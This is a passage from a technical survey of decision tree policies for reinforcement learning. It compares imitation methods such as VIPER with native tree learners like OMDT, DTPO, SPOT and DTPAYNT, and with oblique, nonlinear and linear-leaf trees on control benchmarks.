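*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) gives an example of this in Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. On a 12 × 12 grid, the best policy often goes through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree had at most eight leaves and used some of them to copy the teacher's moves there. The tree hardly ever reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. On a scale where a random policy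 scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and a native tree of the same depth scored 0.68. The teacher was an optimal policy, so a weak teacher does not explain the difference.

A smaller tree may perform almost as well as the best policy. In a slippery maze from *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the agent away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze, but chooses poor moves if the agent slips into that part.

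### Replacing an agent or explaining it

The imitation gap adds to Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. Vos and Verwer repeat one of her reasons, that explanations of a complex model leave out part of it and can mislead. A surrogate tree has the same problem, because it explains its teacher wrongly in any state where the two differ. If they never differed, nobody would need the teacher. Rudin also disputes that readable models always perform worse, and Vos and Verwer's results support her for small tasks. In 8 of their 13 tasks, a tree with at most eight leaves came close to the best possible return.

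A native tree does not help explain a network already in use. Suppose the teacher in the road example has an accident in the right lane at point 6. The best one-test tree keeps left there, so it cannot explain why the teacher was in the right lane. An investigator needs a surrogate with high fidelity at that point, even if it would drive badly.

Replacing a network with a small tree can also reduce performance. On the swing-up version of cart-pole, the better of two networks in Vos and Verwer's 2024 experiments had an average return of 599, while the better of two methods for training 16-leaf trees reached 444. Rudin's argument is strongest when no agent has been deployed yet and a small tree performs about as well as a network.

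### Growing a tree during Q-learning

Conservative Q-Improvement, the method of Roth and colleagues, starts with a single leaf that covers all states and holds one Q-value for each action. The agent acts, and ordinary Q-learning updates the values in the leaf it is in. Each leaf also keeps a list of tests it might add, with separate Q-values for the two sides of each test. The method estimates how much a test would improve the whole policy:

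$$\text{gain} = v\,(v_L\,\Delta_L + v_R\,\Delta_R).$$

Here $v$ is the share of steps the agent spends in the leaf, and $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the shares of those steps that fall on each side of the test. The terms $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_R$ are the best Q-value on each side minus the leaf's current value for the action just taken.

Suppose the agent spends half its time in a leaf whose action has a value of 10. A possible test would send a quarter of these visits left, where another action is worth 14, and the rest right, where the best value is still 10. The gain is 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. The leaf splits only if the gain exceeds a threshold. In the settings that gave the highest return, the threshold started at 10 and shrank by 0.01 per cent per step, so it would take about 30,000 steps to fall to 0.5. After each split the threshold returns to 10, which allows time for the values in the new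 leaves to become accurate.

Older methods such as U-Tree, which aimed for accurate Q-values, could split a leaf even if the best action was the same on both sides. Roth and colleagues compared their method with one of these, Pyeatt's, on a task where a robot steers around obstacles to a goal. After 500,000 training steps, their trees averaged 20 nodes and a return of −18.6, while Pyeatt's averaged 194 nodes and a return of −75.7. When they tuned their method to produce smaller trees, the trees had seven nodes. Nine of the ten runs still averaged a return of −18.8, but one failed to learn a good policy.

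The method needs no model of the environment, but it does not guarantee the best tree for a given size. It only adds tests, so a poor early test stays at the top of the tree. The published results come from a single task and include no comparison with imitation.

### Turning questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network but still produces an exact tree. It changes the task so that the policy sees only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, not the state itself. The bounds start at 0 and 1 after rescaling. At each step, the policy either takes an ordinary action or tests whether a feature is at most some value, and the result narrows that feature's bounds.

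In cart-pole, suppose the rescaled angle of the pole is 0.3. The policy tests whether the angle is at most 0.5. It is, so the bounds on the angle become 0 and 0.5. The policy can now run another test or push the cart. After a push, all the bounds return to 0 and 1, and the tests start again for the next state.

A deterministic policy whose only input is the bounds always gives the same output for the same bounds, so each set of bounds it can reach is a node of a decision tree. To write out the tree, one starts with the widest bounds, looks up the policy's output, and follows both answers to each question until every path ends in an ordinary action. The tree is an exact copy of the trained policy. Each question carries a small penalty, so if several trees are optimal for the original task, the best solution is the one with the shortest paths on average.

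The training procedure, called CUSTARD, works with standard algorithms such as deep Q-networks and PPO. A second network, which takes the full state as input, helps estimate Q-values during training, but the finished policy does not use it. The method does not need a complete model of the task, although Vos and Verwer list it among those that do. Topin and colleagues trained their agents by interaction, and the construction requires only named features with known ranges.

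In a production task with seven types of item, CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about 4 and VIPER's about 6, with almost the same return. The difference in size grew as the task got larger, up to a version with ten types of item and so 1,024 states.

Topin and colleagues also designed a task to expose the imitation gap. An agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10 per cent less reward than the others but has no potholes, while hitting a pothole in the other lanes reduces the reward by 5. A deep tree can steer the agent around the potholes. When the depth limit made this impossible, CUSTARD used the first lane, while VIPER kept copying the teacher's swerves and received less reward.

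Without a depth limit, CUSTARD's results depended on the training algorithm. With a method that stores past episodes, the return averaged 49.2 out of 50 and the trees had a depth of nearly 10. With PPO, the return was 45.4 and the average depth was about 1. A tree with no tests that always stays in the first lane would earn 45, so PPO had learned little more than to stay in that lane.

### Why actor-critic training struggles

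PPO is an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy (the actor) with the help of a second model that estimates values (the critic). *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) tested such algorithms on seven toy classification tasks, each with 16 data points and two features. In every task, a tree of depth 2 could classify all the points correctly, but neither PPO nor TRPO, a related algorithm, consistently found the best tree.

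Kohler and colleagues then built a version that stored the policy in a table and calculated the Q-values exactly. It found the best tree every time. When they replaced the exact Q-values with a neural network's estimates, some runs still succeeded but many failed. When they replaced the table with a neural network, learning stalled at a poor policy within a few rounds. Hiding the state from the actor but not from the critic was therefore a sound approach, and the errors came from the networks.

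Kohler and colleagues explain that a question helps only if useful questions and the right final action follow it, which rarely happens early in training. The policy therefore learns to answer at once, and questions become rare. The standard update for an action is proportional to that action's probability, so a rare action takes a long time to become likely again. The exact version did recover, but they suspect that errors in the Q-values often make recovery too hard. PPO commonly ended with a tree that had no tests.

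Removing that weighting made training much more tolerant of errors. Kohler and colleagues also proved that, for classification, the corrected method gets arbitrarily close to the best tree's score. The proof works because a classifier's answer does not affect which example comes next, so the mix of hidden examples for a given set of bounds stays the same throughout training. In a control task, the mix changes whenever the policy changes, and they left that case unproven.

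Their method also stores a value for every set of bounds. With $d$ features, $p$ thresholds to choose from and at most $M$ questions in a row, there can be up to $(2pd)^M$ sets. Cart-pole has four features, so with three questions the maximum is 512 sets for one threshold and 373,248 for nine.

### Refitting the whole tree

Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), the method in Vos and Verwer's 2024 paper, can revise any test because it fits a new tree every round. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. In each round, the current tree acts for 10,000 steps, and a neural network helps estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. DTPO adjusts the action probabilities in each recorded state accordingly and fits a new regression tree to the adjusted values.

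Suppose a leaf in a cart-pole tree gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, and pushing right works well when the pole leans right but badly when it leans left. The target for "right" might then rise to 0.6 in states where the pole leans right and fall to 0.4 where it leans left, and the regression tree can separate these states with a test on the pole's angle. DTPO keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective on the recorded steps. It regularly tests a version in which each leaf takes its most probable action, and returns the best version found.

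DTPO needs no model of the environment. It follows the gradient of the expected return, as PPO does, and can get stuck at a policy that small changes do not improve. Each round also needs a large batch of experience, because the new tree keeps only what the batch contains.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. DTPO used about 15 million steps per task and usually took no more than two hours. VIPER could take eight hours, most of them spent training its teacher, although they had not optimised the code. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven.

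Several of DTPO's wins had little to do with the imitation gap. In a three-dimensional navigation task, DTPO scored 49.3 and VIPER scored 0, but VIPER's teacher had also scored 0. The clearest evidence for the gap is noughts and crosses, where VIPER's tree fell short of a nearly perfect teacher. DTPO doesn't need to imitate a teacher, but its search for a good tree can still fail. On the 12 × 12 version of Frozen Lake, it scored 0.15, while VIPER's tree scored 0.62, almost as much as its teacher's 0.64. In a separate comparison of tree sizes, the two methods performed about equally well with 128 leaves.

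Evolutionary search uses even less information, since it needs neither gradients nor a model. It runs a population of trees on the task, keeps those with the highest returns, and produces new ones by changing a test or exchanging branches. It has to run a great many candidates and cannot establish whether a better tree exists. Evolution can also produce policy trees other than decision trees. Topin and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Hein, Udluft and Runkler that evolves trees of algebraic operations, where each tree is a formula for calculating an action.

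### Finding the best tree exactly

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a search method for systems that can be run but have no available model. Among all trees that use a fixed set of thresholds, the method finds the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps and proves that none is better. It uses recorded runs to rule out many trees at once. The guarantee applies only to deterministic systems and a given set of starting states.

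Other exact methods need a complete Markov decision process (MDP), which lists every state, every action, the probability of each next state and the reward. Vos and Verwer's 2023 method, Optimal MDP Decision Trees (OMDT), turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. The objective is the expected discounted return:

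$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a), \qquad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a} \ \text{ for every } s.$$

The variable $x_{s,a}$ counts how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P$ gives the transition probabilities.

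On their own, these equations give the best policy of any kind. OMDT restricts the policy to a tree by adding yes-or-no variables that choose one feature and threshold for each test and one action for each leaf. Further constraints trace every state to its leaf and set $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the leaf chooses $a$. This removes the cause of the imitation gap, because the counts come from the tree's own behaviour. A state that the tree never reaches adds nothing to the objective, so using a test on it brings no benefit.

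A commercial solver, Gurobi, then searches for the best tree. It keeps the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward any tree of that depth could get. When the tree's reward is within 0.01 per cent of that limit, the tree is optimal for the whole task, given the model and the depth. If time runs out first, the user still has the best tree found and knows how much better another tree could be at most.

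With a tree depth of 3 and a two-hour time limit, OMDT proved its tree optimal on 7 of 13 tasks. The table gives returns for six of the 13, normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT, 2 hours | Time to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 2 seconds |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 98 seconds |
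| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 50 seconds |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 408 seconds |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | not proved |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | not proved |

Blackjack was the largest task with a proof. Noughts and crosses produced a program with 218,175 constraints, and VIPER found a much better tree for it in 21 seconds. Tasks with few states can also be hard. A stock-ordering task with only 101 states but 100 actions took 2,533 seconds.

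These figures reflect both the imitation gap and the limits of CART's greedy search, which VIPER also relies on. The exclusive-or task uses the kind of rule that greedy splitting fails to find, so VIPER's low score there may come from CART rather than imitation. An exact learner that copied the same teacher would separate the two causes, but Vos and Verwer did not include one.

### SPOT and the limits of its guarantee

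OMDT is slow partly because its equations tie every state to every other. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, break these ties by solving a series of smaller problems. Each round starts from an existing policy and its Q-values, and looks for the tree that solves

$$\max_{\text{tree}} \sum_s \Phi(s)\,Q^{\text{old}}(s,\text{tree}(s)),$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is a weight for each state. SPOT then calculates the new tree's values from the model and starts the next round with them. At the end, it returns the tree with the highest return from all the rounds.

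Because the old values stay fixed within a round, each state's contribution depends only on the leaf it reaches. SPOT calculates an upper limit for a group of trees by taking the best leaf for each state separately and adding up the results. This calculation is quick and can be split across several processors. In a single round on a network protocol with 4,093 states, Gurobi took 11,528 seconds and SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores.

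Xiong and colleagues' main theorem proves that the search in each iteration finds the best decision tree for the old Q-values, and this is the only sense in which the tree they call optimal is optimal. It may not be the best tree for the task, because the old Q-values are based on later decisions that will differ from the tree's own.

A second result does guarantee the overall optimum, but only if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy and every state has a positive weight. The proof assumes that each round can choose the best action separately in every state. A small tree has to use one action for all the states in a leaf, so improving some of them may make others worse. SPOT lacks this guarantee in exactly the cases where the imitation gap arises. In the road example, the optimal policy needs two tests, so the result does not cover a tree with one.

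In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues relaxed even the guarantee for a single round. They stopped each round after five minutes and kept the best tree found. They also chose at random which parts of the tree could change, each with probability one half, and held the rest fixed.

With an hour per task and a tree depth of 3, the largest task on which SPOT found a good tree had 6,825 states. SPOT scored 0.997 on it, but OMDT scored 0.987 in the same time. On the largest task, with 7,958 states, no method did noticeably better than a random policy. SPOT's biggest improvement over OMDT was on the protocol with 4,093 states, where SPOT scored 0.64 and OMDT 0.05. SPOT needed a five-minute OMDT solution as its starting point, and scored about −0.01 without one. Xiong and colleagues report the improvement as 1,202 per cent, which is so large mainly because OMDT's score was close to zero.

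### Deductive synthesis

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* keeps the guarantee for the whole policy and tries to discard large groups of trees at once. Its tool, DTPAYNT, also needs the full MDP. It works on a group of trees as follows:

1. For each state, find every action that at least one tree in the group could choose.
2. Calculate the best policy that uses only these actions, ignoring whether any single tree could represent it. No tree in the group can do better than this policy.
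3. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole group.
4. Otherwise, use a logic solver to check whether a tree in the group represents the policy. If one does, it becomes the new best tree.
5. If none does, divide the group in two and repeat the process for each part.

The tool chooses where to divide a group by looking at a few states in which no single tree can follow the policy. It searches for two trees that differ in one threshold, feature or action and together cover the policy's choices in those states. It then divides the group at that difference.

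With enough time, this procedure always finds the best tree of a given depth. But most runs reached the 20-minute limit before examining every group, so the user gets a good tree without proof that it is the best. In 168 comparisons with OMDT, covering 21 models and eight depths, the two tools performed similarly on small models. On larger models, with up to about 10,000 states, OMDT was never better and often much worse.

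DTPAYNT can also handle some models with around a million states, provided that a very small tree is enough. For one model of that size, it took 547 seconds to find an optimal policy that needs no tests. The policy uses one action wherever that action is available and picks at random elsewhere. For another model, with 1.1 million states, DTPAYNT took 3,135 seconds to find an eight-test tree that scored 0.85. dtControl, a much simpler tool, took one second to write out an optimal policy for the same model as a tree with 12 tests.

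For a communication protocol with 1.5 million states, DTPAYNT could not find a good small tree directly. It started instead from a tree that dtControl had built to copy an optimal policy. DTPAYNT took one branch at a time, kept the rest of the tree fixed and searched for a smaller replacement that kept the tree's return within 1 per cent of the optimum. In 30 minutes it examined 34 branches and replaced 24 of them, which reduced the tree from 236 tests to 22 and its depth from 19 to 6.

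This result depends on a teacher, because the starting tree copies an optimal policy, but the replacements can differ from that policy as long as the return stays high. The size of the reduction also varies. On a second model, with 23,000 states, an hour's work reduced the tree from 841 tests to 452, still far too many to read. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) develops this combination of copying and local search into a separate method for models too large for optimal tree learners.

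## Changing what the tree tests and what its leaves return

Some trees are large because their tests have the wrong form for the task. Plain tests cut only parallel to the axes, so the tree has to approximate a diagonal border between two actions with a staircase, and each step requires another test.

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) measured this staircase problem in a small grid world. An agent starts in a random cell of a square grid and leaves through doors on the left or right side. The best policy is to go left from any cell below the diagonal and right from any cell above it. A plain tree fitted to this policy with VIPER had 9 nodes (four tests) when the grid was five cells wide and 21 nodes (ten tests) when it was ten cells wide, although the rule was the same for both grids.

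A test on a weighted sum of the two coordinates can follow a sloping border without steps. On the smallest grid, with cells numbered from 0 to 4 in each direction, Vasic and colleagues' model, MoËT, learned the border $1.06x + 1.11y = 4$. The sum is 3.28 for the cell at (1, 2), so the agent goes left, and 5.40 for the cell at (3, 2), so it goes right. One such test was enough at every grid size. MoËT combines several trees, but in this example each of its two trees is a single leaf, so the model amounts to one tree with one oblique test.

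### Tests on weighted sums

An oblique test has the form

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d \le b,$$

where the $x$ values are features, the $w$ values are weights and $b$ is the threshold. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes the plain test as the special case in which only one weight is not zero. An oblique tree can therefore represent anything that a plain tree of the same shape can.

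But good oblique tests are much harder to find. With 1,000 examples and four features, a single-feature test can divide the examples in at most 3,996 ways, and CART tries them all. A weighted sum can divide them in about 41 billion ways, so *ORCAID* tries only a sample. It draws a few states at random, calculates the flat surface that passes through them, and measures how well that surface splits the data. After many draws, it keeps the best surface, and if the error is still too high, an evolutionary search adjusts the weights.

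In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) used an existing algorithm that starts each test from a random cut. The results depended so much on the random start that they grew ten trees each time and kept the one with the highest return. Trees grown this way can differ even on the same data, which adds to the instability plain trees already show when the data changes.

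Their main question was which states to show the tree. They compared three ways of collecting 30,000 states labelled by the teacher:

- **Episodes:** the states come from the teacher's own runs, as in behaviour cloning.
- **Bounding box:** the states are random points in a box somewhat larger than the region the teacher visits.
- **Iterative:** the first 20,000 states come from the teacher's runs. In each of ten further rounds, the best tree so far acts, and the teacher labels 1,000 of the states it reaches. This is close to DAgger, which collects its data with the latest tree.

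For each task, the table shows the smallest depth at which the average return reached the pass mark. The tasks include acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link arm, and mountain car, in which it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley.

| Task | Plain, episodes | Oblique, episodes | Oblique, box | Plain, iterative | Oblique, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | over 10 | 1 | 1 |
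| Cart-pole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
| Lunar lander | over 10 | over 10 | 2 | over 10 | 2 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 1 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 | 1 |
| Pendulum | over 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Oblique splits and extra data each helped little alone, but together they solved every task. With only the teacher's episodes, oblique trees were shallower than plain ones only on the pendulum, and extra data helped plain trees only on that task too. A likely reason is that the teacher's episodes are concentrated in a small region, where many differently tilted borders fit equally well. The tilt matters only when the tree strays from that region, and only the extra data covers those states.

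The bounding box also covers them, but it includes physically impossible states, such as those whose sine and cosine belong to different angles. Other states in the box are possible, but the teacher never visits them, so its outputs there are arbitrary. In mountain car, the network had patches of odd actions in regions it never visited, and the tree learned some of them.

The iterative method had an advantage unrelated to its data because it could choose its final tree from 110 candidates instead of ten. But on cart-pole, one run over all ten depths took about 2,040 seconds, compared with 187 for the episode method.

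Several trees had higher returns than their teachers. In the continuous version of mountain car, the tree with a single test did best, and the returns of deeper trees fell towards the teacher's as they copied it more closely. A higher return is useful if the tree is to replace the teacher, but a tree meant to explain the teacher should also reproduce its mistakes, which these small trees did not do.

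### Counting nodes and counting coefficients

Engelhardt and colleagues' cart-pole tree has a single test:

$$4.904\,x - 0.183\,v + 19.150\,\theta + 1.520\,\omega \le -0.0003.$$

Here $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and turning speed. If the sum is above the threshold, the cart goes right. The plain four-leaf tree that Vos and Verwer print performs the same task, so the two can be compared fairly.

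| | Plain tree | Oblique tree |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 3 |
| Tests | 3 | 1 |
| Weights and thresholds to read | 3 | 5 |
| Actions in the leaves | 4 | 2 |
| Weights, thresholds and actions together | 7 | 7 |
| Work to explain one action | 2 comparisons | 4 multiplications, 3 additions or subtractions, 1 comparison |

The oblique tree has less than half as many nodes but the same total number of coefficients and actions. It is harder to put into words. Suppose the cart is half a unit to the right of the centre, the pole leans left by 0.05 radians, and neither is moving. The sum is about 1.5, so the cart goes right, away from both the centre and the lean. This is sound control, even though it looks like a mistake, because the pole has to lean left before the cart can travel left underneath it. The rule keeps pushing the cart right until the lean reaches about 7 degrees, which a reader would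 have to work out from the ratio of two weights.

A weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, partly because the features have different units. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore varied each weight and measured the effect on the return. The angle mattered most, and the threshold had to stay close to zero. Setting the velocity's weight to zero changed almost nothing, so a reader could drop that term. In cart-pole the most important feature had the largest weight, but this was not true of many other tests.

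Sometimes the weights have a physical meaning. Near the upright position, the top test of the pendulum tree compares the turning speed with about −5.3 times the tilt. Engelhardt and colleagues relate this to the speed a freely swinging pendulum needs to come to rest exactly upright. Their formula has an extra factor of two under the square root. The correct speed for small tilts is about −3.9 times the tilt, so the tree's rule brings the pendulum up somewhat faster. A weighted sum is also easier to follow when its readers already use one. Bridge engineers combine the condition of a bridge's parts into a health index, and the study of bridge maintenance compares an oblique test to starting a repair when such an index crosses a limit.

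The case for oblique tests is stronger on lunar lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft using eight features. The oblique tree has three tests and 31 parameters, while no plain tree up to depth 10 reached the pass mark. But depth can be a misleading measure of a tree's size. The swing-up tree has a depth of only 7 but 890 parameters, by Engelhardt and colleagues' count.

*ORCAID* counts coefficients instead of nodes, which is a better basis for comparing different kinds of tree. But in a plain tree, it counts every feature at every leaf, even if the path to that leaf doesn't test it. The four-leaf cart-pole tree would score 16 on this part of the count alone, although it has only three tests. The paper also reports that its models are easier to interpret than plain trees in most tasks, but the judges were six language models, not people.

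### Nonlinear tests

Tests can also multiply, divide and square features. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) builds each test from a weighted sum of a few terms such as $x_1x_2^{-2}$, with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3. A test may also take the absolute value of the sum, which lets a single test pick out a band of states instead of everything on one side of a border.

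An outer evolutionary search proposes the form of the test, meaning which features appear and with which exponents. For each form, an inner search finds the weights that give the lowest Gini impurity. Among forms with impurity below a set limit, the outer search prefers the one with the fewest non-zero exponents. CART, by contrast, looks for the purest split and relies on a size limit to keep the tree simple.

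On cart-pole, one tree with a single test agreed with the teacher in 91 per cent of states and achieved the maximum return of 200. With each feature rescaled to run from 1 to 2, the rule is to push left if

$$2.39 \le \frac{x}{\theta^2} + \frac{3.50}{\omega^2} \le 5.06$$

and to push right otherwise. Dhebar and colleagues explain that when the pole is falling left, $\theta$ and $\omega$ are both close to 1, the condition is always true, and the cart goes left. This is not quite right. With both values at 1, the expression in the middle equals $x + 3.5$, which exceeds 5.06 once $x$ is above 1.56. If the cart is far enough to the right, the rule therefore pushes right while the pole falls left. Such states may never occur in practice, since the return was perfect. Still, the people who produced this rule misread it, and it has only two terms.

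In lunar lander, a tree with six levels of tests, fitted to ordinary recordings, agreed with the teacher on 82 per cent of test examples but completed only 48 per cent of its landings. When Dhebar and colleagues balanced the training data so that each action had about the same number of states, agreement fell to 72 per cent but completed landings rose to 93 per cent. Actions that are rare in ordinary recordings are evidently important for landing.

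One of the balanced trees had 26 tests. Dhebar and colleagues kept only its top three levels, which contain four tests, and the smaller tree completed 51 per cent of its landings. They then adjusted all its weights to increase its return on the task, and the figure rose to 96 per cent. This last stage of training did not use the teacher network, so the final tree is weaker evidence about how that network decides.

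### Formulas in the leaves

A tree can also keep the simple tests but have a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action or value. In 2018 Liu, Schulte and colleagues used linear model U-trees to copy a network's Q-values. According to Dhebar and colleagues, each test in these trees uses one feature, and each leaf estimates the Q-values with a weighted sum of all the features.

Linear formulas in the leaves suit Q-values because these values change gradually from state to state, and a tree with constant leaves needs many tests to approximate them. The formulas also create diagonal borders between actions that do not appear in the tree's tests. Suppose a cart-pole leaf values "push left" at $80 - 30\theta - 5\omega$ and "push right" at $80 + 30\theta + 5\omega$. Pushing right is better whenever $60\theta + 10\omega$ is positive, which is an oblique test inside the leaf. The tree's own tests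 do not show this, so a reader has to compare the formulas for all the actions to find out what the agent will do.

When actions are continuous, the formula can give the action directly. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a network that docks a simulated ship in a model of Trondheim harbour. The network receives nine features, including the ship's distance from its berth, its speed and the position of the nearest obstacle. It sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two. The tree runs alongside the network, and each leaf holds five formulas, one for each control.

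The explanation comes from the formula in the current leaf. Each feature's share is

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_k |w_k x_k|},$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's weight and $x_f$ its current value. If distance contributes 6 to a thruster's force, speed contributes −3 and heading contributes 1, their shares are 60, −30 and 10 per cent. The display can update in real time, because the tree only has to find the right leaf and evaluate its formulas.

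These shares leave out the path to the leaf, although Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that it matters. The ship may be in a particular leaf because an obstacle is close, yet the obstacle gets no credit if the leaf's formula doesn't use it. A leaf with a constant output gives no explanation at all. Features whose value is zero also get a share of zero. If the ship has stopped, for example, its speed gets no credit, even if the thrusters are reacting to the stop.

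The most useful finding is that restricting the order of the tests can improve a tree. A greedy search that could use any feature at any point produced a tree with 467 leaves. Gjærum and colleagues then made the search try the ship's position and heading first, the nearest obstacle next and the velocities last, to match how a ship's guidance system works. The new trees were smaller, quicker to build and more accurate. For the angle of one rear thruster, the average error fell from 14.1 degrees with the original tree to 4.8 degrees with a new tree of 100 leaves and 3.7 degrees with one of 312. The restriction probably helped because greedy searches often choose poor tests, and knowledge of the task ruled some of them out.

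None of these trees is small enough to read. With eight usable features and a constant in each formula, the 312-leaf tree can hold about 14,000 coefficients. The trees also don't always steer like the network. On one difficult approach, according to the paper's text, both smaller trees completed the docking and the 467-leaf tree hit the edge of the harbour, but the caption lists all three as failures. The network performed better than the trees, so it remained in control. The shares shown to the crew therefore describe the tree's decision, which may differ from the network's.

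*ORCAID* combines such formulas with oblique tests. It scores each test by how well separate formulas fit the two sides, which favours splits where the teacher's control law changes. It then merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both almost as well, and drops features that hardly affect the result. On the continuous version of mountain car, this leaves two rules that perform as well as the original network. One sets the push to $0.8x + 0.4$ and the other to $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity.

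Across the paper's nine control tasks, plain trees with constant leaves often had much lower returns than *ORCAID*. Cubist, an older method with single-feature conditions and linear formulas, had similar returns in most tasks but always produced larger models. This suggests that the formulas account for most of the return, and that the oblique tests and the merging mainly make the models smaller.

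### Grouping states by value and movement

The trees discussed so far group states in which the agent should act alike. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, keep the plain single-feature tests but change the way the algorithm chooses them. Their tree groups states that are alike in three respects: the action the agent takes, the reward it goes on to collect, and the way the state changes in the next step. Each candidate test gets the score

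$$\text{score} = w_A\frac{\Delta_A}{I_A} + w_V\frac{\Delta_V}{I_V} + w_D\frac{\Delta_D}{I_D}.$$

The subscripts stand for action, value and change of state (the derivative). Each $\Delta$ is how much the test reduces impurity, and each $I$ is the impurity of the whole data set, which puts the three terms on the same scale. The user sets the weights $w$.

Suppose one test removes 40 per cent of the impurity in actions, 10 per cent in values and 10 per cent in changes. A second test removes 20 per cent, 30 per cent and 25 per cent respectively. A tree built using only actions would use the first test. If all three are weighted by one third, the first test scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the tree would use the second.

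The method needs only recordings of states, actions and rewards and never queries the teacher, so it works for agents whose inner workings are inaccessible. Each leaf predicts the action, the future reward and the next change of state. The tree also records how often the agent moves from one leaf to another, so a user can trace a likely route from one kind of situation to another. Such routes are closer to the explanations people gave in the StarCraft II study, most of which referred to later actions.

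The tree needs more leaves because they serve three purposes. Bewley and Lawry tested this on a simulated car that drives along a road with a wall at each end. With up to 200 leaves, a tree that weighted the three purposes equally predicted actions almost as well as one built only to predict actions. The gap was widest at around 50 to 100 leaves, which is more than most people would want to read. Value predictions lost more accuracy, because future reward often varied within regions where the car always took the same action.

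For lunar lander they used a tree with 450 leaves and studied it through charts. The agent behaved asymmetrically even though the task is symmetrical. When it approached from the right, it took a wider curve, sometimes missed the landing zone and then had to shuffle along the ground into position. It also recovered smoothly from a tilt to one side but overshot when tilted to the other. A tree that predicted only actions would not show where these habits lead or how they hurt performance. The routes need to be read with some caution, because the tree treats every state in a leaf as equally likely to lead to the next leaf, so it can join two moves that the agent would never make in sequence.

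### Objects and relations as features

A better feature can remove a staircase without changing the kind of tree. Al-Tamari and Kadour's "pole urgency" feature, a weighted sum, did this for the pendulum. The reader still has to understand this named sum, but only once.

For agents that see images, the tree usually tests objects instead of pixels, because anyone who knows the game can understand a test on the ball's height. Finding the objects can be fairly simple in older video games, which draw each one from a small fixed picture called a sprite. A program can search the screen for that picture and report its coordinates. The trees for Pong depended on features of this kind.

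Many relations are still diagonal when a tree tests coordinates. Suppose a tree has to test whether the agent is in the same row as a key on an 8 × 8 grid. The two row numbers are equal along a diagonal, and any leaf of a plain tree that contains two of the eight matching pairs also contains pairs that do not match. The tree therefore needs at least eight leaves for the matches alone. A logical predicate, which is a true-or-false statement about objects, reduces this to the single test "the agent is in the key's row".

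Saulières places this idea in relational reinforcement learning, where the agent reasons about objects and the relations between them instead of raw data. Predicates can also apply to situations the agent has not met. For example, "in the key's row" means the same on a grid of any size, unlike "row number at most 5". Garrido-Merchán likewise found that rules about relations kept working when the grid changed size.

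The drawback is that somebody has to choose the predicates. If the teacher's behaviour depends on something they leave out, the tree cannot represent it and will show the behaviour as depending on whichever chosen predicates vary with it.

### When a network supplies the features

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) hands this choice to a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text. The method, iTRACE, works as follows:

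1. The model looks at sample images and a short description of the task, and lists the features that matter for the next action. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's position and sideways speed.
2. A separate program, Segment Anything, divides each image into regions. The model writes code that calculates the features from these regions.
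3. The code is too slow for training, so a small neural network learns to predict its output directly from the image. In the skiing game this is around 20,000 times faster.
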